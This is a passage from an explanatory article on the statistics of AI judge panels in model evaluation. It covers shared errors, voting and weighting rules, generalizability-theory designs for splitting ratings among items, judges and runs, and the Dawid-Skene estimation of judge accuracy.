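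The second row measures how well the judges' votes estimate the way people would divide, without assuming that each item has one correct label. Suppose 60 per cent of people choose one label, 30 per cent a second and 10 per cent a third, while the judges split 90, 10 and 0. The squared differences between these shares are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which sum to 0.14. A random sample of m people would have an expected squared error of (1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²)/m, or 0.54/m. This equals the panel's error when m is 0.54/0.14, so the panel does as well as a sample of almost four people. On MNLI, the 32 judges estimated the division of opinion about as well as 2.3 randomly chosen people would.

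The third row measures how many different ways the judges depart from the human distribution. It uses the Kish formula with the average squared correlation in place of the average correlation. Squaring turns a correlation of 0.5 into 0.25, so the result is larger than with the usual Kish formula. On MNLI, the average squared correlation was 0.212, which gives 32/(1 + 31 × 0.212), or about 4.2. Li and colleagues then convert this into the number of simulated human raters whose errors would be equally varied.

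A panel can have a high value in the third row and still be inaccurate, because judges who err in many different ways can average to something far from the human distribution, especially if each judge is far from it individually. The first row is the one to use for a majority verdict, and the second is the one to use for estimating what share of people would find a comment toxic. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited supply of similar judges would raise the values in the second row only to 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66 on the ChaosNLI tasks.

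Changing which judges were on a panel helped more than adding judges. For each of the four datasets, Li and colleagues started with panels of the five and seven most accurate judges and tried replacing one or two members. In all eight cases, they found a swap that raised both the panel's accuracy and the variety of its errors. On MNLI, for example, a swap raised the five-judge panel's majority accuracy from 73.3 to 74.1 per cent and its effective size by the third measure from 2.7 to 3.5. Across the eight cases, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and effective size by 25 to 56 per cent. The panels' estimates of how people's labels divide also improved in every case.

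The incoming judges ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, while those they replaced ranked between 1st and 6th. A strong judge that repeats the others' mistakes can contribute less than a weaker judge that makes different ones. In Kohli's panel, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy by 1.3 points, even though its own accuracy was about average.

Many of the accuracy gains are so small that chance could explain them. A gain of 0.1 points is one item in 1,000, and Li and colleagues chose each panel from several thousand candidates using the same items they then used to measure its accuracy. Evaluators who use this method should choose the panel on one set of labelled items and test it on another.

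### Does a panel beat a single judge?

Early evidence favoured panels. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Pat Verga and colleagues reported that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets. Their panel included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now old. Kohli reconciles this with later results by saying that Verga and colleagues compared panels with the average judge. A panel can beat its average member, or a larger model outside the panel, without beating its best member.

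This can happen even when errors are independent. Suppose one judge is right 80 per cent of the time and two others are right 65 per cent of the time. A majority vote is then right 78.7 per cent of the time, which is well above the judges' average of 70 per cent but slightly below the best judge's accuracy. Kohli's MNLI results fit the same pattern. The panel of nine judges was right 72.0 per cent of the time, 4.5 points above the judges' average of 67.5 per cent but only 0.2 points above the best judge.

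Without gold labels, an evaluator may not know which judge is best, and a panel protects against choosing a bad one. With a few hundred labels, the evaluator can look for the best judge and use it alone for much less than the cost of a panel.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, compared panels of judges with their best members, using small open models of up to 14 billion parameters. The judges saw a question, the reference answer and a model's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55 per cent of the time across eight benchmarks. Of the ten possible three-judge panels drawn from the five best judges, the best was right 89.61 per cent of the time and the worst 88.82 per cent. Even the best panel's gain over Phi-4, 0.06 points, is smaller than the standard error of about 0.12 points for a single accuracy figure. Laddha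 and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to mistakes that the top judges share.

Laddha and colleagues also let three judges debate. Each judge gave a verdict, read the others' reasoning, and could revise its answer over up to five rounds. No debate matched the accuracy of its strongest participant working alone. The best debate reached 87.04 per cent, against 87.81 per cent for the same model on its own, and the best debate between different models fell 3.29 points short of its strongest member. They suggest that a judge with a confident wrong answer can persuade another to abandon a correct one. Debate also makes the final votes less independent, since each judge has read the others' arguments.

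Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues tested 27 models on German law exams in *GradeLegal* (2026) and found that a panel could agree with examiners' marks more closely than its own best member did, by up to 0.15 in weighted kappa. Panels of open models narrowed the gap to the strongest closed model but did not close it, so an evaluator with access to that model would still have done better by using it alone. Their later paper, *GPBAM* (2026), cites this study as showing that pooling several models follows examiners' marks more closely than any single model does, which is a broader claim than the study supports.

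The size of the gain is also uncertain. The figure of 0.15 probably overstates what pooling would do for new exams, because it is the largest improvement Zubaer and colleagues found across many comparisons on few scripts. They graded 71 criminal-law scripts and 16 public-law scripts using several kinds of prompt, with and without a model solution and a marking guide. Each set of scripts answered a single case.

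Still, the task may help explain why pooling worked better here. Examiners mark German law exams from 0 to 18, and weighted kappa falls when a judge is too strict or too lenient. If the correct mark is 8 and two judges give 5 and 10, their average of 7.5 is closer than either. Judges that only decide whether a solution matches a reference answer give no intermediate scores to average. Long legal essays also leave more room for errors that other judges don't share than short questions with known answers do. The best single models reached a kappa of 0.91 in public law but only 0.60 in criminal law, where the scripts were about four times as long.

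Adding judges does not always improve accuracy, even when they rate on a scale. Rao and Callison-Burch took the median of their judges' ratings, and no panel was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. On most of their datasets, Jev and the language models were all too strict on average. Pooling corrects strictness only if other judges on the panel are lenient.

### When every judge agrees

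Unanimous verdicts are more reliable than split ones, but judges who share the same mistakes can still be unanimously wrong. In Kohli's MNLI experiment, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9 per cent of these verdicts were right. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right 63.1 per cent of the time. If the judges had been independent, only about 0.02 per cent of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, rather than 9.1 per cent. This matters because evaluators often treat a unanimous verdict as settled and send only disputed items to human reviewers.

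On these figures, human reviewers following such a policy would have to read the 681 disputed items, more than two thirds of the total, and could correct about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. The other 29 would remain, and the evaluator would not know which items they affected.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, measured how well disagreement identifies wrong verdicts on five benchmarks with panels of 5 to 17 judges. They calculated how often the vote was more evenly split on a randomly chosen wrong verdict than on a randomly chosen right one. Disagreement scored between 0.52 and 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Chatbot Arena, where the gold label is which of two responses a person preferred, the majority was wrong on 34 per cent of all items and on 25 per cent of the half on which the judges agreed most.

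Ba and colleagues tried to find the remaining errors with a risk score that needs no gold labels. It combines the panel's uncertainty, how far each judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' answers would predict, and how much the verdict depends on details such as the order of the two responses. When they accepted only the lowest-risk half of the Chatbot Arena items, the error rate fell to 20 per cent. The score also did better than simpler measures on items where at least 80 per cent of the judges agreed. In one case, all 17 judges preferred the response that the person had rejected, and the risk score flagged the item because the verdict was unusually sensitive to the order of the responses.

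This method can find verdicts that are unanimous but unstable. It is much worse at finding a mistake that every judge makes confidently in either order. Ba and colleagues warn that a low risk score does not guarantee a correct verdict when judges share systematic errors.

A judge can also be confident in an error that other judges share. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven datasets with rating scales and checked how the three language models had rated the same cases. Of the models' 252 verdicts, 242 (96 per cent) repeated Jev's answer, compared with about 50 per cent expected if the judges' errors had been independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, 87 per cent of verdicts repeated its answer, compared with an expected 48 per cent.

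People had also disagreed on most of these cases. Several people had rated 72 of Jev's 84 confident errors, and they were unanimous on only 10 of those, so some of the "errors" may be defensible ratings. Even so, asking a second AI judge to confirm a confident first judge's ratings would have exposed few of the cases where the human label differed. An evaluator who relies on agreement between judges therefore needs people to check a random sample of the verdicts on which the judges agree, as well as the disputed ones.

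## Is it better to add prompts, judges or repeated runs?

An evaluator can collect more ratings by adding test prompts, adding judges, or running the same judges again. The best choice depends on where the error comes from. If one judge favours a particular model's style, adding prompts will not correct that bias, and a set of ten unrepresentative prompts stays unrepresentative however many judges rate the responses. Rerunning the same judges is usually the worst use of a fixed number of ratings.

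### Separating the sources of error

Generalizability theory divides error by source, whereas classical test theory puts it all into a single term, E. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out the theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Robert Brennan's textbook *Generalizability Theory* (2001) gives a later account. Each source of variation in the design, such as items, judges or runs, is called a facet. A variance component is the part of the total variation due to one facet or a combination of facets.

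Suppose judge 1 gives model A an average of 4.0 and model B an average of 3.5, while judge 2 gives them 3.0 and 2.5. Judge 2 scores both models one point lower, so A's lead stays the same. This difference belongs to the judge component. Now suppose judge 3 gives A 3.2 and B 3.6. Judge 3 disagrees with the other two about which model is better, which adds to the model-by-judge component. Similarly, the model-by-item component is large when different models do well on different prompts.

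Analysts estimate the variance components in a generalizability study, or G study. In the simplest design, every judge scores every model's response to every item. Even equally good models would get somewhat different averages by chance, so the analyst estimates this chance variation from how much the gaps between models change across items and judges, and subtracts it from the variation in the averages. Judges also need to score the same responses more than once so that the analyst can tell a judge's consistent reaction to a particular response from random noise.

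A decision study, or D study, then uses the components to predict how reliable a new design would be. When all models face the same items and judges, the formulas are:

error variance = V_mi/n_i + V_mj/n_j + V_rest/(n_i × n_j)

reliability = V_m / (V_m + error variance)

V_m is the variance of the models' true averages, V_mi is the model-by-item component and V_mj is the model-by-judge component. V_rest covers everything else that affects comparisons, including run-to-run noise. The design has n_i items and n_j judges. With several runs, the run-to-run part of V_rest is also divided by the number of runs. Item difficulty and judge strictness are not in the formula because they raise or lower every model's score equally.

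### Splitting 100 ratings per model

As an invented example, suppose an evaluator can collect 100 ratings per model, and a G study has estimated variance components of 0.10 for model, 0.30 for model-by-item, 0.04 for model-by-judge and 0.60 for the residual. With one judge and 100 items, the error variance is 0.30/100 + 0.04/1 + 0.60/100 = 0.049, so reliability is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.049), or about 0.67.

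| Design | Model-by-item error | Model-by-judge error | Remaining error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge, 100 items | 0.003 | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.67 |
| 1 judge, 50 items, 2 runs | 0.006 | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.66 |
| 2 judges, 50 items | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.76 |
| 4 judges, 25 items | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.78 |
| 10 judges, 10 items | 0.030 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.71 |
| 1 judge, unlimited items | 0 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.71 |

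The model-by-judge component is the smallest of the four, but it causes about four fifths of the error in the first design because that design has only one judge. Adding items does not reduce this error, so reliability with a single judge cannot exceed 0.10/0.14, or 0.71, however many items the judge scores. Four judges scoring only 25 items do better than that. With ten judges and ten items, most of the error comes from the choice of items.

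For a fixed number of ratings, the best ratio of items to judges equals the ratio of their variance components, here 0.30/0.04, or 7.5. With 100 ratings, that gives about 27 items and 3.7 judges, so four judges rating the same 25 items is close to the best split.

In the row with two runs, all of the remaining variance is assumed to be run-to-run noise, which is the most favourable assumption for repeating. Repeating still does slightly worse than using each rating on a new item, because a new item reduces the noise as much as a second run does and also reduces the model-by-item error.

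Other variance components can reverse the choice between adding items and adding judges. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment* gives an example in which raters marked people's performance on tasks. The person-by-task component was 0.493. The person-by-rater component was zero, meaning that no rater consistently favoured particular people, so extra raters would do little to improve reliability. Ten tasks with one rater gave a reliability of 0.82, while five tasks with three raters gave only 0.73, despite needing 15 ratings per person instead of 10.

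### How reliable can one judge be?

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a single-author preprint, estimated these components for AI judges from about 350,000 judgments. On three public sets of open-ended prompts (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2), nine judges scored responses from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) three times each, from 0 to 5. A fourth set consisted of items chosen because models' scores on them differed widely.

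For each set, the table gives the ceiling, which is the reliability of one judge with unlimited items. It also gives the number of judges needed to reach a reliability of 0.8, a conventional minimum, with 30 items and three runs.

| Item set | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed, from the nine | Judges needed, from the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
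| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Items chosen to separate models | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The smaller panel omits three judges that few evaluators would choose: a deliberately weak one, an old model, and a copy of another judge accessed through a different provider. Including them lowered the MT-Bench ceiling from 0.798 to 0.600. Anand therefore argues that a reliability figure is undefined unless the researcher says which judges it covers.

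The preprint's estimate of 0.798 is too close to 0.8 to support its further claim that a single current judge cannot reach 0.8 on MT-Bench with any number of items. The formula does imply a ceiling, but the estimate's 95 per cent interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87. The Arena-Hard estimates are less certain than the others because they rest on only 17 items.

Changing the judges' instructions helped as much as changing the panel. The first results used a generic rubric that asked for one overall score. Anand repeated the MT-Bench test with the benchmark's own template, which uses a scale from 1 to 10 and supplies reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the systems, items and eight judges common to both versions, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798. (The six current judges have the same ceiling by coincidence.) The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items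 fell from 18 to 3. The wording, scale and reference answers all changed together, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them mattered. Reference answers are a plausible cause, since they give every judge the same standard.

With this template, items and judges could substitute for each other only up to a point. Two judges on 30 items reached a reliability of 0.75, which one judge could match with 77 items. Three judges on 30 items reached 0.78, which one judge could match only with 209. The number of items needed grows without limit as the target approaches the highest reliability one judge can reach.

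A reliability coefficient does not tell an evaluator how far apart two models must be before the difference is convincing. For this, Anand uses the minimum detectable difference:

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

The 2 is there because both models' scores contain error. In the worked example, the threshold is 0.61 points for one judge on 100 items and 0.46 points for four judges on 25. On MT-Bench, with one judge from the panel of nine and the generic rubric, the threshold was 0.63 points out of 5 with 30 items and 0.54 with all 80. The preprint compares these figures with 17 improvements on MT-Bench reported in other papers. The median improvement was 0.17 points, and all 17 were below the threshold.

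The improvements may still have been real. The threshold is calculated as if the judge were drawn at random from a panel that includes the deliberately weak one, so it would probably be lower for a paper that used a strong judge and the original template. It would be lower still for a paper that claimed only that its model did better according to one named judge.

Reliability also depends on which systems are in the study. More than half of the variance between systems on MT-Bench came from the three prompt configurations rather than the models. When Anand treated the model as the object of measurement, the nine-judge ceiling fell from 0.600 to 0.404. Neighbouring systems in the top ten were only about 0.01 points apart, and a single judge put them in the wrong order 45 to 49 per cent of the time. Three judges did little better. Differences this small decide leaderboard positions, though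 they may not matter to users.

### Scoring responses or comparing them

All of these results come from pointwise scoring, in which a judge scores one response at a time. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses and chooses the better one. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 items. They made each comparison twice in each order. Anand then removed incomplete data and averaged the two orders, which gave a ceiling of 0.986 for one judge.

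One probable reason is that judges use scales differently. If one judge spreads its scores from 1 to 5 and another keeps them between 3 and 4, they disagree about how far apart two models are even when they rank the models identically. In pointwise scoring, this disagreement adds to the model-by-judge component. It largely disappears when judges only choose a winner.

The evidence that pairwise comparison is generally better than pointwise scoring is weaker than the gap between 0.986 and 0.600 suggests. The pairwise analysis covered only 11 systems, which were easy to separate because their win rates ranged from 10 to 87 per cent. Without the 2023 models, the pairwise ceiling was 0.954 to 0.974. Anand points out that the pairwise uncertainty intervals still lie above every pointwise ceiling, but this is true only for the nine-judge panel. With six current judges, pointwise scoring reached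 0.929 on one item set, which is within the wider pairwise interval. A fair test would use the same systems, items and judges for both methods.

Pairwise comparison also introduces a position bias that pointwise scoring avoids. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. This advantage varied between systems, reaching 25 points, so it does not cancel when comparing two systems' win rates. For comparison, the median gain in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points. Evaluators can remove most of this bias by running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the number of ratings.

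Even with balanced orders, pairwise results are imprecise for small differences. The minimum detectable difference with one judge was 19.1 percentage points on 30 items and 10.1 points on 500. Of the 53 published gains, 37 were smaller than the minimum detectable difference for the benchmark's usual number of items. So although a ceiling of 0.986 means that judges hardly disagree about which systems are better overall, a few hundred comparisons may not be enough to separate two similar systems.

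### How uncertain is one model's score?

Sometimes an evaluator wants a model's score in its own right, such as the share of its responses that are safe. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), another single-author preprint, estimated how much such a score depends on the choice of judges, items and instructions. The safety analysis used 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, which funded the work. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, produced 141 usable responses. Three judges rated these as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the judges' instructions and eight runs of each wording.

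| Source of variation | Share of the variance of the mean |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Item, within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge | 16.7% |
| Wording-by-judge | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | under 0.5% |

The three sources that involve judges account for 73 per cent of the variance. The share is between 68 and 83 per cent when any one judge is left out, so the result doesn't depend on a single judge. About 94 per cent of the verdicts were "safe", and the judges disagreed mostly about borderline responses.

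These shares describe the error that remains after averaging, so they partly depend on how many items and judges were used. The study averaged over 141 items but only three judges, which left much more of the judge variance than of the item variance. An evaluation with ten judges and ten items would have a very different breakdown.

The small share for wording means only that no wording made the judges as a group much stricter or more lenient. Individual judges did react to the wording, but in different ways, which is why the wording-by-judge share is 12.4 per cent. An evaluator who uses one judge therefore gets scores that depend partly on how that judge reacts to the wording.

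Researchers usually calculate standard errors from the variation between items and ignore the choice of judge and wording. Messing found that these standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent too small in this application and in another where models rated political ideology.

Collecting more items can make a confidence interval more misleading when all the scores come from one judge and one wording. In a simulation based on matches from Chatbot Arena, Messing calculated the usual 95 per cent intervals from one judge and one wording, and checked how often they contained the average over three judges and five wordings. They did so reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78 per cent of the time with 2,000. The extra matches narrowed the interval around the single judge's average, which differed from the panel's.

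For the safety items, a D study compared 360 possible designs. The starting point was one judge, one wording and 141 items. Using fewer items and more judges could reduce the standard error by 9 per cent with the same number of ratings. Keeping all the items and using three judges and three wordings would reduce it by 49 per cent with nine times as many ratings. If all the ratings had been independent, that increase would have reduced it by 67 per cent. The full design, with all five wordings and eight runs, uses 120 times as many ratings as the starting point but would reduce the error by only a further 5 per cent.

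Averaging over judges and wordings also brought the results closer to human preferences on Chatbot Arena, especially when judges scored responses separately instead of comparing them. With separate scoring, agreement with people's votes rose from 67.0 per cent for a single judge to 72.5 per cent after averaging. With pairwise comparison, it rose from 68.3 to 69.6 per cent. The two methods may have declared winners in different numbers of matches, so the differences between them are only approximate.

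The results differ for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, because it is graded with an answer key. Questions accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance of the mean, and the three components involving prompt wording for only 2.7 per cent, so the obvious way to improve the estimate is to add more questions. But this too depends on which wordings the study includes. Messing excluded a fifth wording that did not tell the models to answer with a letter, which caused many cut-off responses. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the share of variance involving wording to 70 per cent.

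### Ranking models or estimating one score?

In their preprints, Anand and Messing agree that adding judges is often worthwhile, but they measure different errors. Anand examines whether the same models would outscore the others if the judges and items were different. Messing examines how much a single average score would change, which also depends on how strict the judges are.

Suppose judges' strictness in the worked example has a variance of 0.20. The reliability of the ranking stays the same, but the error variance of a single model's score rises by 0.20 with one judge on 100 items (from 0.049 to 0.249) and by 0.05 with four judges on 25 items (from 0.028 to 0.078). Differences in item difficulty would increase it further.

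Neither result can replace the other. Messing does not estimate a model-by-judge component, which sets the single-judge ceiling for rankings, so the 43.8 per cent for judge choice doesn't measure how often a different judge would change which model looks safest. Conversely, judges who agree on a ranking may still disagree about whether a model reaches a pass mark.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in the first but not in the second, because the choice of benchmark questions adds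 uncertainty to estimates of generalized accuracy.

The report recommends that evaluators say which of the two they are estimating, choose a statistical model that suits it, and disclose the model's assumptions. It demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. These mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. The added precision depends on extra assumptions about how difficulty and ability vary, and evaluators can check some of these against the data.

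Evaluators can also choose whether to make a claim about the verdicts of a particular panel of judges or of any reasonable panel. The corrected intervals that Messing proposes allow for new judges, so they are too wide for a claim about a fixed panel. In simulations, they contained the fixed panel's average 99 to 100 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 95.

### When are repeated runs worth it?

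At every budget that Anand examined, the best design ran each judge once per item. On MT-Bench, the best use of 120 ratings per system was 30 items and four judges; for 1,080 ratings, it was 108 items and ten judges. Repeats were also inefficient on MMLU, where they were new answers from the model instead of new ratings from a judge. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the allocation that the D study recommended.

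Running the same judge through several providers is hardly better than running it repeatedly through one. In the nine-judge panel, the copied judge and the original disagreed only 1.4 to 5.0 per cent as much as different current models disagreed with one another.

Repeated runs can also make scores look more precise than they are. Some benchmarks calculate their uncertainty intervals only from the variation between runs, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Messing reanalysed the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computing tasks for AI agents. The published intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

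An evaluator still needs to repeat some ratings to measure run-to-run noise, and has to check that the judges produce a new rating each time. In the first round of data collection for Anand, the service that relayed requests to the judges had stored their earlier answers, and 99.8 per cent of the repeats came back identical. An evaluator who missed this would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

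Repeated ratings are also more useful when new items take a lot of work to produce. In an audit like Petri's, producing a transcript can take dozens of turns between two models, while judging it takes much less work, so it makes sense to collect several ratings of each transcript, preferably from different judges.

Asking the model the same questions again is the natural way to reduce error in benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed and the only uncertainty left is how consistently the model answers them. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, gives an example from two sets of reasoning questions on which models averaged about 83 per cent. Models answered individual questions about tables more consistently than those about logical fallacies, so repeats would add more information on the fallacy questions. The table questions differed more from one another, so a larger sample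 of them would help more with generalized accuracy.

### Human and AI raters of student essays

G studies can also compare human and AI graders on the same material. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) uses 120 short pieces of writing from 30 American college students learning Chinese, who each wrote two stories and two email replies. Two trained human raters and seven AI models scored every piece from 0 to 6.

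With two raters and two tasks of each type, reliability was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI ones. The AI raters differed less in average strictness than the humans, but they disagreed more about which students were better. Adding a second human rater improved reliability considerably, while adding a third improved it little. A reliability of 0.8 required four tasks of each type with one human rater, but only two of each with two.

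The study also shows why a high correlation between raters can be misleading. Two human raters' scores on the same email task correlated at about 0.85, but one rater's score on one task had a reliability of only 0.54 as a measure of how well the student writes such emails in general. For AI raters, the corresponding figures were 0.65 and 0.29. The second figure is lower in each case because many students did well on one email and badly on the other, and a correlation within one task does not count this as error. An evaluator who tests judges on a single prompt will likewise overestimate their reliability.

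The gap between 0.81 and 0.71 may not apply to current judges, because the AI raters ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to models such as Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimates are also uncertain because there were only 30 students and two human raters. Anand found the opposite pattern on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings. Disagreement about which systems were better was 0.07 to 0.13 times as large as the true differences between systems for AI judges, 0.34 times for experts and 0.67 times for crowd workers. That comparison covers only one quality of the summaries.

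### Errors that every judge shares

Like the Spearman-Brown formula, a G study treats errors shared by all judges as true variance. A panel of nine judges can therefore look highly reliable even if it is worth only about two independent votes.

In the SummEval data, adding judges and items improved reliability more than agreement with experts. Moving from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. The rank correlation with the experts' consensus rose only from 0.596 to 0.710 and stopped improving before the largest designs. No design identified the experts' top three systems much better than chance, with recovery between 23 and 32 per cent compared with about 19 per cent for guessing.

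With an outside criterion, analysts can apply the same method to the judges' errors. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much each teacher's pupils had learned. They divided the variation in the squared differences between ratings and learning among models, prompts, lessons and rubric questions. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15 per cent of it, which suggests that replacing the judge or rewording its instructions would leave most of the error in place. The judges' own mistakes may overlap less than this figure suggests, because measures of pupils' learning are noisy and an error in the measure affects every judge's result for that lesson.

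## What is the best way to combine ratings?

No rule is best for every panel. A mean or a majority vote works well when the judges are about equally good. When some are much better than others, it helps to give the better ones more weight, and several methods can estimate the weights without gold labels. But these methods infer which judges are good from how their ratings agree, so they generally can't detect an error that most of the panel shares.

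### False alarms and misses

The simplest rules for combining yes-or-no verdicts differ in how many graders must flag a response. Suppose 200 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and three graders, whose errors are independent, each catch 80 per cent of the harmful responses and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Rule | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
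| One grader alone | 40 | 490 |
| Flag if any grader flags | 2 | 1,398 |
| Flag if a majority flags | 21 | 71 |
| Flag if all three flag | 98 | 1 |

The majority makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single grader. "Flag if any grader flags" misses almost no harmful responses, but seven out of eight of its flags are false alarms. That may be acceptable if people will review every flagged response. The rule is a poor way to estimate how often a model causes harm, because it would give a rate of 16 per cent when the correct rate is 2 per cent. The estimated rate also rises with the size of the panel. With nine such graders, the rule would flag 37 per cent of harmless responses.

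For numerical scores, the usual choice is between the mean and the median. If three judges score a response 2, 2 and 9 for harmfulness, the mean is 4.3 and the median is 2. The median limits the effect of one erratic judge, but it also hides the harm if only that judge noticed it. It is also less precise when errors are normally distributed, with the median of five judges about as precise as the mean of three or four. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest, is a compromise.

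*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) recommends a majority vote for single labels and a median or trimmed mean for numerical scores. If kappa is low, it recommends switching to a method that estimates each judge's reliability. However, kappa can also be low because harm is rare or because the judges define harm differently, and weighting the judges better would solve neither problem.

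### Weighting judges by accuracy

Suppose three judges with independent errors are right 90, 60 and 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote is right when all three judges are right (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324), when the best judge and exactly one other are right (0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432), or when only the two weaker judges are right (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036). The vote is therefore right 79.2 per cent of the time, which is less accurate than the best judge alone.

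The best weight for a judge with accuracy p is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

This gives the best judge a weight of 2.20 and each of the others 0.41. The two weaker judges have a combined weight of 0.81, so they cannot outvote the best judge, and accuracy returns to 90 per cent. Six judges with 60 per cent accuracy would have to vote together to overrule the best judge. If the two weaker judges were right 80 per cent of the time, they would have weights of 1.39 each and could outvote the best judge together. The weighted vote would then be the same as a majority vote, with an accuracy of 92.8 per cent.

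Many graders are better at recognising harmful responses than harmless ones, or the reverse. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives the version of the rule for this case. It starts with the log-odds that a response is harmful before any ratings. Each flag adds ln(catch rate / false-alarm rate), and each pass adds ln(miss rate / correct-pass rate), which is negative for any useful grader. The total can be converted into a probability of harm.

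The evaluator can then choose a threshold according to how bad each kind of error is. If missing a harmful response is ten times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag every response with a probability of harm above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Which simple rule best does this depends on the graders' error rates. For the graders in the table, a response flagged by one of the three has only a 1.4 per cent probability of being harmful, while a response flagged by two has a 52 per cent probability, so the majority rule is best. If each grader instead caught 60 per cent of harmful responses and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of harmless ones, a response with a single flag would have a 17 per cent probability of being harmful, and "flag if any grader flags" would be best.

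### Estimating accuracy without gold labels

In practice, evaluators rarely know their judges' error rates. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate them from the ratings alone. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to recover patients' true answers from the answers that had been recorded. Their algorithm describes each judge by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the judge gives each label to responses of each true kind. For yes-or-no verdicts on harm, it works as follows:

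1. Guess the label of every response by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and fill in each judge's confusion matrix. Estimate the overall share of harmful responses in the same way.
3. Use the matrices and the overall share to calculate the probability that each response is harmful, as in the weighted vote.
4. Fill in the matrices again using these probabilities. A response with a 70 per cent probability of harm counts as 0.7 of a harmful response and 0.3 of a harmless one.
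5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the three judges, A, B and C, have accuracies of 90, 60 and 60 per cent, half of the responses are harmful, and each judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses. Judge A agrees with the majority 82 per cent of the time, and B and C each agree with it 76 per cent of the time, so these are the first estimates of their accuracy. With enough responses and enough rounds, the estimates settle at the correct values of 90 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B and C.

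It may seem surprising that ratings alone can reveal who is right. The information comes from how often each pair of judges agrees. A agrees with B 58 per cent of the time and with C 58 per cent, while B and C agree 52 per cent of the time. If errors are independent, then for any two judges

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. The left-hand side is 0.16 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.04 for B and C. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves (2p − 1)² for judge A, which is 0.64, so A's accuracy must be 0.9 (or 0.1, if we allow judges who are usually wrong).

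### Shared mistakes look like accuracy

This calculation assumes that errors are independent given the true label. Suppose B and C are still right only 60 per cent of the time but make mostly the same mistakes, so they agree on 90 per cent of responses. Their agreement term rises from 0.04 to 0.80, and the calculation now estimates accuracy at 59 per cent for A and 95 per cent each for B and C. When B and C agree, the algorithm assigns their verdict a probability of more than 99 per cent, but it is right only 61 per cent of the time.

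Collecting more responses would not expose the mistake, because independent judges with accuracies of 59, 95 and 95 per cent would produce exactly the same pattern of votes as these three judges.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out another assumption, that a judge's error rates are the same for every response with the same true label. AI judges often fail together on hard responses, which violates both assumptions.

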